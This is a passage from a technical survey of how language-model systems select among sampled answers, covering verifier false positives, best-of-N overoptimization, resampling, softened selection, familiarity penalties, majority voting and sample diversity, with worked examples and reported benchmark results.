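The public tests of CodeContests come close to the uneven pattern, accepting no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Using the rates he measured on these tests, Iyengar simulated budgets equivalent to 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples from Llama-3-8B, choosing a mix of models for each budget in advance. Accuracy was 2.9%, 7.1%, 11.0% and 15.3%. Each fourfold increase added about four points, with no sign of levelling off. False positives also set a limit on accuracy here, but at these budgets the shortage of correct programs matters more.

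### Small budgets reveal little about the limit

With a single draw, the formula reduces to *tp*, so the false-positive rate has no effect. With a few draws it has little effect, because the system loses accuracy to false positives only if a wrong candidate passes, and the chance of that is at most N*f*(1 − *p*). If *f* is 0.1% and the system draws ten candidates, accuracy is at most one percentage point lower than with a verifier that has the same *t* and no false positives.

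Results from a few draws can therefore make a bad verifier look fine. On the problem with *p* = 0.02, five draws give 7.9% accuracy when *f* is 10% and 9.6% when *f* is 0.1%. Telling these accuracies apart would take a large experiment, even though the limits with more draws are 17% and 95%.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove a stronger result for verifiers that give a score, where the designer can require a higher score by allowing more draws. Even when accuracy is known for every number of draws up to some limit, the accuracy eventually reached with more draws could usually still be 0% or 100%. In their experiments on GSM8K, two Qwen3 judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few draws and differed only with more.

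The limit is easier to find for a fixed pass-or-fail verifier, because the whole curve for a problem depends only on *a* and *s*. Measuring those two numbers in a pilot is enough to calculate the limit, without extending a curve by eye.

How much this helps in practice depends on the verifier. Iyengar used pilots to forecast accuracy out to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier, his method was wrong by 1.9 points on average, while a power law fitted to the pilot results was wrong by 7.6 because it predicted continued growth after accuracy had levelled off. With the real CodeContests tests, the errors were 2.1 points for his method and 2.8 for the power law. The power law was slightly better at forecasting coverage alone.

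### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent. As Bae points out, this assumption holds when every candidate comes from the same prompt and sampling settings. It fails when later attempts depend on earlier ones, for instance when a model is given the error message from its last program and tries again. The formula can still apply to such a system if each "candidate" is a whole run, including all its retries, and the runs are independent.

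Iyengar warns that identical or nearly identical answers may make his forecasts less accurate at large N. The formula still holds when answers repeat, as long as the draws are independent and each repeat counts as a separate candidate. But if the system deletes duplicates before choosing, the limit is no longer *a*/*s*, because a wrong answer that appeared once is as likely to be chosen as a correct answer that appeared twenty times.

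The three rates must also stay fixed across draws on a given problem, though they may differ between problems. Changing the generator changes *f* as well as *p*, so raising only *p* in the formula to represent a better model may overestimate the limit.

When these conditions hold, the formula predicts accuracy well on real answers. Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of a few GSM8K questions and used the verifier's error rates to predict the accuracy of resampling. For the one generator they examined closely, the predictions were within a percentage point. They estimated the error rates from the same responses they used to test the predictions, so this tests the formula, not whether a small pilot could forecast accuracy. On GPQA, the formula matched simulations to within 0.2 points when Iyengar gave it each question's true rates.

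The easiest assumption to drop is that the system chooses at random among accepted answers. It could instead take a vote among them or rank them by a score. Accuracy can then be higher or lower than *a*/*s*, depending on whether the method favours correct or wrong answers.

### A plateau, not a decline

As N grows, *a*/*s* stays constant on every problem while the chance of submitting an answer rises, so selected accuracy cannot fall on any problem or on average over a benchmark. Under these assumptions, selected accuracy levels off when a pass-or-fail verifier has false positives.

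Answers accepted later in the search are less likely to be correct, which is easy to mistake for falling accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues explain why with a calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They count 58% of exercises as easy and the rest as hard, and use the accuracy and false-positive figures given earlier. A program that passes on the first draw is 84% likely to be correct, compared with 42% for one that passes on the third draw after two rejections. The chance that a passing program is correct stays the same for each exercise, but nearly all the exercises still unsolved after two draws are hard.

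*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how to select training examples for mathematical reasoning, reports the same pattern in real data. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more samples. The study estimates the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as *f*(1 − *p*)/*s*. If the first accepted answer to a problem comes around the fiftieth draw, *s* is probably near 1/50, so even a 1% false-positive rate gives that answer about a 50% chance of being wrong.

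These late answers still cannot reduce selected accuracy, because the alternative was to submit nothing, which also counts as a failure. Results can get worse with more draws if, for example, a wrong answer is penalized more than no answer. In the example with two problems, going from 5 draws to 100 raises the share of correct submissions from 40% to 49% but the share of wrong ones from 28% to 51%, so the system ends up worse off if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one. The downward-bending curves that Stroebl and colleagues report all include a penalty of this kind.

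The other possibility is that the system submits the highest-scoring candidate and the highest scores are misleading. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can lose accuracy with more samples only if, within some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct.

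## Selecting by score without picking overrated answers

Best-of-N submits the highest-scoring candidate, which in a large pool comes from the extreme upper end of the verifier's scores. Best-of-N can therefore fail even when the verifier ranks almost all answers correctly, if the few it scores highest are wrong.

### One overrated answer in a thousand

Suppose half of a generator's answers to a problem are correct. The verifier scores every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores higher than any correct answer. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains at least one correct answer and none of these overrated ones. The chance that a pool of N has no overrated answer is 0.999^N. From that we subtract the chance that all N candidates are ordinary wrong answers, 0.499^N:

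selected accuracy = 0.999^N − 0.499^N.

For comparison, imagine a much cruder verifier that gives top marks to one correct answer in five and scores all other answers at random.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of an overrated answer in the pool | Accuracy, first verifier | Accuracy, crude verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 81% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 100% |

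With the first verifier, accuracy peaks at 98.9% for nine candidates and falls almost to zero by 10,000. Nine candidates almost always include a correct answer, so more candidates mostly raise the chance of including an overrated wrong one.

People often summarize a scoring verifier by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. That chance is 99.8% for the first verifier and 60% for the crude one, yet the crude one gives better results for any pool of 29 or more answers.

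The first verifier's scores are still useful. Accuracy collapses only because best-of-N always takes the highest-scoring answer. If the designer instead set a pass mark just above the scores of ordinary wrong answers and submitted a random candidate that passed, the false-positive rate would be 0.2% and accuracy would level off at 99.8%.

### Early measurements of the decline

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found such a decline with a trained verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each and labeled every solution correct or incorrect. They then trained a second model on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. For each test problem, the system normally sampled 100 solutions and submitted the one that the second model scored highest.

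With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 solutions, then fell as it grew further. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. *Goodhart's Law Example*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this passage to illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

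Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to the rise and fall in answer quality as selection gets stronger. Measuring true quality at many levels of selection would take an impractical number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of the human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's judgments, selected answers by proxy score and measured the result by gold score. These experiments therefore show how far two models' scores diverge under selection, which may differ from how far a reward model's scores diverge from human judgment.

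For best-of-N, the gain in gold score over an unselected answer follows

gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's ordinary answers. If no scores are tied, the KL divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The distance therefore grows slowly, from 1.2 at N = 10 to 1.9 at N = 100 and 2.4 at N = 1,000.

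The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at N = 100, the formula still gives 92% of the maximum gain at N = 1,000, and the gain doesn't reach zero until about 5 million candidates. In the fitted curve, the proxy's errors build up gradually, so the decline is far gentler than the collapse in the example above, where all the harmful errors sit at the very top of the scale.

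Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger generators gained less from selection, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones. Reinforcement learning against the proxy produced a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that version also fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

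The quality of a proxy also depends on how many human or simulated comparisons it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a curve that accounts for this. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The fit held for both best-of-N and a method that shifts the generator's probabilities towards high-scoring answers.

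### What the ROC curve determines

Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, accuracy on a problem depends only on the generator's chance *p* of being correct and the verifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the verifier's true-positive rate *t* against its false-positive rate *f* as the pass mark moves from the strictest setting to the most lenient. Strict pass marks lie at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and lenient ones at the top right.

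The accuracy of best-of-N is

1 − N(1 − *p*) ∫ ψ(*f*)^(N−1) d*f*, with ψ(*f*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *t*),

where the integral runs over *f* from 0 to 1. ψ is the chance that a single draw scores below the pass mark in question. The integral adds up, over all possible scores, the chance that one candidate is a wrong answer with that score and the other N − 1 all score lower. In the example with overrated answers, *t* is zero until *f* reaches 0.2% and 100% from there on, and the formula reduces to 0.999^N − 0.499^N.

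With two candidates, only the area under the curve matters. This area is the chance that a random correct answer outranks a random wrong one, so average quality is exactly the right measure for best-of-2. As N grows, ψ^(N−1) shrinks to almost nothing everywhere except at the strictest pass marks, and the rest of the curve loses its influence. (Results from small pools are a poor forecast of results from large ones for the same reason.)

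As more answers are sampled, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the slope of the curve at its bottom left corner, which is the ratio *t*/*f* at the strictest pass marks. If that ratio is *r*, the limit is *pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*). For a generator that is right half the time, a ratio of 9 gives 90%. The first verifier in the example has a ratio of zero, because only overrated answers meet the strictest pass marks, so its accuracy approaches zero. The crude verifier's accuracy approaches 100%, because some correct answers and no wrong ones meet its strictest pass mark.

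Resampling until an answer clears a pass mark, which Dorner and colleagues call rejection sampling, approaches the same limit as the pass mark rises. The winner of a huge pool almost always has an extremely high score, so submitting it is much like submitting the first answer to clear an extremely high pass mark. Dorner and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail verdict approaches the same distribution of answers as resampling, if the training puts almost no weight on staying close to the original model. The same limit may therefore apply to training.

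When the number of draws is limited, resampling makes better use of them than best-of-N. Suppose the verifier is perfect and the generator is right on 25% of draws. Resampling takes four draws on average and always ends with a correct answer. Best-of-4 also uses four draws, but its accuracy is only 68% because all four can be wrong. Resampling does better because it stops at the first correct answer, which leaves more draws for the runs that need them. Dorner and colleagues prove that resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, provided higher-scoring answers are never less likely to be correct.

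They tested this on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. The two larger Qwen3 judges mentioned earlier scored each answer from 0 to 10 five times, and the system used the average. Resampling was more accurate for the same number of draws, but the advantage disappeared at larger budgets. On one question they examined closely, resampling still did better even though the scores from the verifier, Llama-3.2-3B, did not fully meet the condition in the proof.

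Best-of-N remains popular partly because it is easier to run. The number of draws is known in advance, and they can all happen at once. With resampling, the designer controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the pass mark, and has to decide what to do when no answer passes. In the benchmark tests, Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws and counted the question as wrong if no answer had passed.

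Resampling doesn't protect against overrated answers if the pass mark is too high. In the example, a pass mark just above the ordinary wrong answers gives 99.8% accuracy after an average of two draws, while one above the correct answers gives 0% accuracy after an average of 1,000.

### Limiting how often a rare answer can win

Without labeled answers, a designer cannot know where the overrated scores begin. Retraining the verifier is one option, but some methods change only how the system uses the verifier's scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the verifier's average error, ε², which is the mean squared difference between its score and an answer's true quality over the generator's ordinary output.

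A verifier with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare answers. If the generator gives an answer with probability 1/N, that answer's squared error is weighted by only 1/N in the mean squared error. The verifier can therefore overrate the answer by as much as ε√N while its mean squared error stays within ε², and a pool of N candidates has about a 63% chance of containing that answer.

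Huang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the loss. For some combinations of generator and verifier, best-of-N does worse than a good alternative by at least about ε√N, which grows with the number of answers sampled, N. In the example, if correct answers are worth 1 and the overrated answers score slightly more than 1, ε² is about 0.001, so the bound reaches 1, the entire range of quality, at N = 1,000.

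A small pool, on the other hand, may not contain a good answer. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss is on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method can reduce it to the order of ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and the rarity of good answers. A particular verifier may do much better than these worst cases.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, which turns scores into probabilities of acceptance. The designer chooses a caution setting. The system draws N answers and finds the cutoff that their scores exceed by an average equal to this setting, with scores below the cutoff counted as exceeding it by zero. It then goes through answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises linearly from zero at the cutoff to one at the highest possible score. It outputs the first answer it accepts, or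 one last draw if it accepts none.

In the example, we can use each answer's percentile, from 0 to 1, as its score. A caution setting of 0.125 then puts the cutoff at the median. The system accepts almost every overrated answer it considers and about half of the correct ones. But correct answers are 500 times as common, so accuracy is 99.6% however large N becomes. A larger pool no longer favours overrated answers, because the system doesn't look for the highest score in the pool. A much smaller caution setting would move the cutoff towards the top and bring the problem back.

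Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that, for a fixed setting, does not weaken as N grows. With the ideal setting, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. But the ideal setting depends on ε and on how rare good answers are, so in practice the designer has to tune it on labeled data.

They compared the two methods at N = 8,192. The results below show the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single answer, with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the generator.

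| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped most with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N was worse than submitting the first answer. It made no clear difference with the two largest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses pessimism's best setting but only runs best-of-N with all 8,192 candidates. Many differences were not statistically significant on MATH and on the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU.

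Huang and colleagues explain this with their theory, which predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when an answer is only right or wrong. They expect a larger advantage when quality has more levels, for instance if the grader also checks the proof behind a final answer, but they did not test this.

### Softening the choice

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. The highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item the most, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be overrated.

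One proposed remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. A candidate with score *u* is selected with probability proportional to e^(λ*u*), where the designer chooses λ. Setting λ to zero gives every candidate the same chance, and a very large value reproduces ordinary best-of-N.

With percentiles as scores and a very large pool, λ = 10 gives 98% accuracy in the example with overrated answers. The system selects the highest-scoring answers at most about ten times as often as the generator produces them, so one that makes up 0.1% of draws makes up about 1% of submissions. With λ = 1,000, accuracy is 37%, the same as for best-of-1,000, so softening the choice helps only if λ is well chosen.

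If answers are weighted exponentially by raw score, a single extreme score can get an enormous weight. This is partly why Huang and colleagues prefer weights that rise linearly with the score. Converting scores to percentiles also avoids the problem, because percentiles don't reflect how far the top score is above the rest.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of candidates. It comes very close to the distribution that exponential weights would give with an unlimited pool. It is also simpler than soft best-of-N, because the designer tunes only the average number of candidates instead of both N and λ.

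Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses these settings using a set of answers with both verifier scores and true ratings. For soft best-of-N, it searches for the λ at which higher scores no longer go with higher true quality among the answers the system would select. Putting more weight on high scores improves the average selected answer below that λ and worsens it above. For ordinary best-of-N, the same principle gives the best pool size, which is nine in the example.

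A small random sample of labeled answers may be useless for this purpose. If one answer in 1,000 is overrated, 200 labeled answers have an 82% chance of containing none. The verifier's ranking would then look perfect, and the largest possible N or λ would seem best. Scoring a large unlabeled pool for each problem and labeling the top answers is more informative, since those are the answers best-of-N would submit.

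Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the best setting easy to find. They state it for any pattern of true quality, which is too general. Suppose the top 0.01% of scores belong to correct answers, the rest of the top 1% to wrong ones, the rest of the upper half to correct ones and the lower half to wrong ones. The accuracy of best-of-N is then 49% with one candidate, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000 and above 99.9% with 100,000. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it. A designer who isn't sure this condition is met should test a wide range of pool sizes.

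Their first experiment created the problem artificially. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They treated these scores as the true quality, except at the top of the scale, where they made true quality fall as the score rose. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, with around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N.

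The second experiment followed the proxy and gold design. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately altered. They then applied the methods to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where overoptimization occurred, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached peak quality and avoided the decline. In some runs, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and the best choice was to ignore the proxy. The proxies were tiny by current standards, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how much it would help with a modern reward model.

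### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Softer selection treats all high scores as equally suspect, whether the answer is excellent or merely strange. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to tell the two apart by lowering an answer's score according to how unusual it is. They assume that a reward model is reliable on the kind of answer the generator usually gives and unreliable on unusual ones.

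They use the reward model's internal activations to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. These are the numbers the model computes on the way to a score. They sample ordinary answers from the generator to GSM8K training questions, then train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's activations on those answers. This training needs no correctness labels. The predictor's error should be larger on candidates that are unlike the answers it was trained on. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and submits the candidate with the highest result. The penalty takes about as much compute as the score.

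The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the main reward model was OASST, which did worst in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them non-mathematical.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
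|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. In Yu and colleagues' figures, accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points between its peak and N = 512, although they describe it as rising steadily with N.

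On the other two benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer. Although the predictor had seen only GSM8K questions, its measure of familiarity carried over to new tasks better than the reward model's scores did. This supports the penalty, but it also shows how poor the reward model was. Selecting by its scores lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 1.7% at N = 512.

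Two examples show how the penalty changed the rankings. In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between David's and Raymond's amounts. One long solution halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and left out the required final line. It had the highest reward score of 1,000 candidates, but the penalty dropped it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct solution moved from 976th to first.

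The second solution followed the required format and the first did not, so part of the improvement may come from format rather than better reasoning. The low scores on MATH-500 also suggest that format affected the results. Bay and Yearick report that a single answer from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model of the same family, is right on about 27% of the same problems, twice the best result in the table. The prompts or the grading must have differed, and many of the failures that Yu and colleagues counted were probably answers in the wrong format.

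They also varied the design on GSM8K. At N = 512, weighting the penalty at 80% and the reward score at 20% worked best, although any penalty weight from 60% upwards worked nearly as well. A predictor that learned the activations too accurately did worse, because it could also reproduce them for strange answers and so failed to flag those answers. Using a random network's activations instead of the reward model's improved results much less.

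The study used only small reward models and a small generator. With a stronger reward model, the penalty might have less to correct. The penalty could also do harm on hard problems, where the correct solution may be the unfamiliar one. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often the penalty rejected a rare correct answer that the reward model alone would have chosen.

### Voting instead of scoring

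Majority voting avoids the rare overrated answer, because an answer that appears once in 1,000 draws cannot win a vote. In the example, half of all draws are correct, so the correct answer almost always wins the vote in a large pool, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another.

Voting still fails when the most common answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick call the resulting limit on accuracy the modal ceiling, and measured it using released samples. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting accuracy levelled off at 87% while coverage reached 100%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, voting accuracy levelled off at 97%.

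The gap was wider on harder problems. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, coverage was 88%, but voting reached only 45% accuracy, little better than with 64 answers. Voting leveled off early because the answers were repetitive, with only about thirteen different ones among the 256 for a typical problem.

A correct answer doesn't need more than half of the votes to win. On MATH-500, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so more than half of the 45% that voting got right were problems the model usually got wrong. The correct answer still won on those problems because the wrong answers were scattered over many values. If 30% of sampled answers are correct and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10%, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly be right.

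Best-of-N can select a wrong answer that appears only once if its score is high enough. Voting ignores scores, so it fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer, which reduces the influence of a single overrated candidate. But for a rare correct answer to win, its candidates need far higher scores than those of a common wrong answer.

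A pilot can show which weakness matters more for a given system by checking, for each problem, whether the most common answer is correct and whether the highest-scoring answers in a large pool are too. If the most common answer is usually wrong but the highest-scoring ones are usually right, the verifier provides information that a vote would lose. In the reverse case, as with the reward model on BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by score can be worse than not selecting at all.

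## Deciding how varied the samples should be

Extra samples help little if they all repeat the same mistake. A designer can make the samples more varied by raising the sampling temperature, changing the prompt or plan, or drawing from several models. Any of these can produce correct answers that the original setup almost never gives. They also change the kinds of wrong answers in the pool, and a verifier that reliably rejected the old kinds may miss many of the new ones.

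### The same change on an easy and a hard problem

The verifier from the earlier example ranks answers correctly except for one overrated answer in 1,000. Suppose diversification makes overrated answers ten times as common, one in 100, and half of all draws are still correct. With 100 candidates, the chance that none is overrated falls from 90% to 37%, and so does best-of-N accuracy. Coverage is almost 100% either way, so tracking coverage alone would not reveal the loss. Drawing fewer candidates recovers much of it, but the best achievable accuracy still falls from 98.9% with nine candidates to 92.8% with six.

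The result is different on a problem that the generator almost never solves. If a share *h* of draws are overrated and a share *p* are correct, then

accuracy of best-of-N = (1 − *h*)^N − (1 − *h* − *p*)^N.

The table applies this formula to both problems with N = 100.

| Problem | Sampling | Correct draws | Overrated draws | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ordinary | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
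| Easy | Varied | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 100% | 37% |
| Hard | Ordinary | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Hard | Varied | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 99% | 36% |

On the hard problem, diverse sampling does much better than ordinary sampling even though it brings in just as many overrated answers, because there were almost no correct answers to lose. With these rates and 100 candidates, diverse sampling can help only on problems where ordinary sampling has less than about a 40% chance of finding a correct answer.

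The damage also depends on how the system selects answers. With a pass mark just above the scores of ordinary wrong answers, the same tenfold increase would lower the accuracy limit on the easy problem only from 99.8% to 98.0%. For any pass-or-fail verifier, variety raises the limit on a problem only if it multiplies the odds of a correct draw by more than it multiplies *f*/*t*. If the odds double while *f*/*t* triples, coverage rises but the limit falls.

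### Raising the temperature

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Higher settings make unlikely tokens more common, which can lead the model away from a wrong solution it would otherwise repeat.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects results on individual problems. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each problem, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 or more temperatures.

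At zero temperature a model gives the same answer to a problem every time. If that answer is right, raising the temperature can only lower the success rate. If it is wrong, the success rate usually rises to a single peak as the temperature increases, then falls as the output degrades into nonsense. The best temperature differs between problems, and the useful range tends to be narrower for hard ones.

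This suggests sampling at several temperatures, but the benefit was modest. The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some sample counts. Most of that advantage disappeared once Orly and colleagues tuned the single temperature to the number of samples. Spreading samples evenly over the whole temperature range did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but it requires no tuning.

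Mixing temperatures often adds little, and it helps mainly when the temperature that suits one problem is nearly useless for another. Suppose a model solves one problem on 10% of draws at a low temperature and 6% at a high one, and the rates are reversed for a second problem. Twenty draws at either temperature give an average coverage of 79%, and ten at each give 81%. If the weaker rate were 2% instead of 6%, mixing would raise coverage from 61% to 72%.

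The effect of a higher temperature on the verifier is less clear. It produces unusual wording and reasoning, which a reward model may have seen little of in training. But many of the additional errors will be garbled text or programs that crash, which are easy to reject. Because these obvious failures add to the number of wrong answers, the false-positive rate could fall even as overrated answers become more common per hundred draws. For best-of-N, the designer needs to watch the number of overrated answers per hundred draws. The experiments by Orly and colleagues cannot settle this because they measured only coverage.

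### Varying the prompt or the plan

Temperature changes individual tokens, but the model may still follow the same approach. A different prompt can change the approach. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, had language models propose ideas for solving a problem, then added a different idea to the prompt for each attempt. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. The table shows coverage with 100 candidates. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions.

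| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added ideas | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0% | 74.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| Four different models | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

On all three benchmarks, coverage was higher when the answers shared less wording. But variety for its own sake did not help. In a separate test, ideas about the problem worked best, while ideas for baking recipes and repeating the question word for word did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

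The 4.3-point gain on HumanEval amounts to seven exercises. The benchmark's tests accept many wrong programs, so a new kind of wrong program may have passed on some of the seven.

Wang and colleagues also prove that varied prompts raise coverage if success differs from prompt to prompt and no prompt is much worse than the original. Suppose one prompt solves a problem on 20% of draws and another never solves it. If a designer who doesn't know which is which picks one at random and uses it for all ten draws, the chance of at least one correct answer is 45%. Using each prompt five times raises that chance to 67%.

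The same arithmetic applies to answers that fool the verifier. If one of the two prompts produces an overrated answer on 20% of draws and the other never does, using both instead of one chosen at random raises the chance of having an overrated answer in the pool from 45% to 67%. The average frequency of overrated answers is 10% in both cases. Varied prompts can therefore make best-of-N more likely to encounter a verifier error, even if no prompt is worse than before, because the pool includes more kinds of wrong answers.

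Voting gains less from this kind of variety, because a newly found correct answer usually appears in too few samples to win. On MATH, Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts did not consistently improve majority voting.

The clearest evidence for varied sampling comes from problems that a model almost never solves. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, collected programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in at most two of 64 ordinary attempts. They then had the model plan before writing any code, either by listing several approaches with estimated probabilities or by building a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use, and following different branches. They put each approach into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction. With the same number of sampled solutions, both methods produced more correct programs than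 ordinary sampling.

Their main results are for the model after they trained it on these solutions. They gave it ordinary prompts and used hidden tests to check whether its programs were correct. The figures are averages over hard problems from two benchmarks not used in training.

| Training data | Success on one draw | Coverage with 64 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
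| 64 ordinary attempts per problem | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 4 attempts per problem, from a tree of plans | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 attempts per problem, from a list of plans | 1.8% | 17.5% |

In the row for ordinary attempts and the two rows below it, Gurung and colleagues trained only on correct solutions. Training on *incorrect* solutions from varied plans still gave better coverage than training on correct solutions from ordinary attempts, so the benefit came largely from the range of approaches.

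If a verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, raising the success rate on a problem from 0.2% to 1.8% would increase the verifier's precision from 4% to 27%. The false-positive rate would have to rise about ninefold to cancel this improvement, and Gurung and colleagues did not measure whether it rose.

In a second experiment, raising the temperature was a better source of variety than planning. The model planned the next passage of a story, and a plan's score depended on how much it helped predict the real text. Ordinary sampling produced at least one plan above the lowest threshold for 1,921 of 6,295 passages, compared with 2,775 for the tree of plans and 5,326 for sampling at a temperature of 1.5. There was no correct plan to check against, so these counts don't show whether readers would prefer the higher-scoring plans.

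### Mixing models

Two models trained by different companies mostly fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent.

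Other pairs of models on MATH and CodeContests had estimated correlations between 0.67 and 0.96. Assuming independence overstated the benefit of mixing by as much as 7 points. When Iyengar estimated the correlation from a pilot and included it in the forecast, the average error fell from 2.8 points to 0.4.

Software agents overlap in a similar way. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems that had submitted results, and 67 were each solved by fewer than one system in 20. Some of these issues may have tests that reject reasonable fixes. But the benchmark's tests also accept some wrong patches, and 175 systems had a chance to submit one, so the count of 474 issues solved at least once may be too high.

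Iyengar proves that a second model adds coverage, even if it isn't better overall, if it does better than the first on the problems the first would still fail after using the whole budget. Two strong models with the same weaknesses may therefore be a worse combination than a strong model and a weaker one with different training. The pilot has to compare the models' results problem by problem, because average accuracy doesn't show whether they fail on the same problems.

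Mixing models also changes the verifier's error rates. Suppose two models attempt a hard problem, and the tests accept all correct programs. Model A is right on 2% of draws and has a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the rate Iyengar measured for Vicuna-7B on HumanEval. Model B is right on 5% of draws and has a false-positive rate of 31%, the rate Iyengar measured for GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

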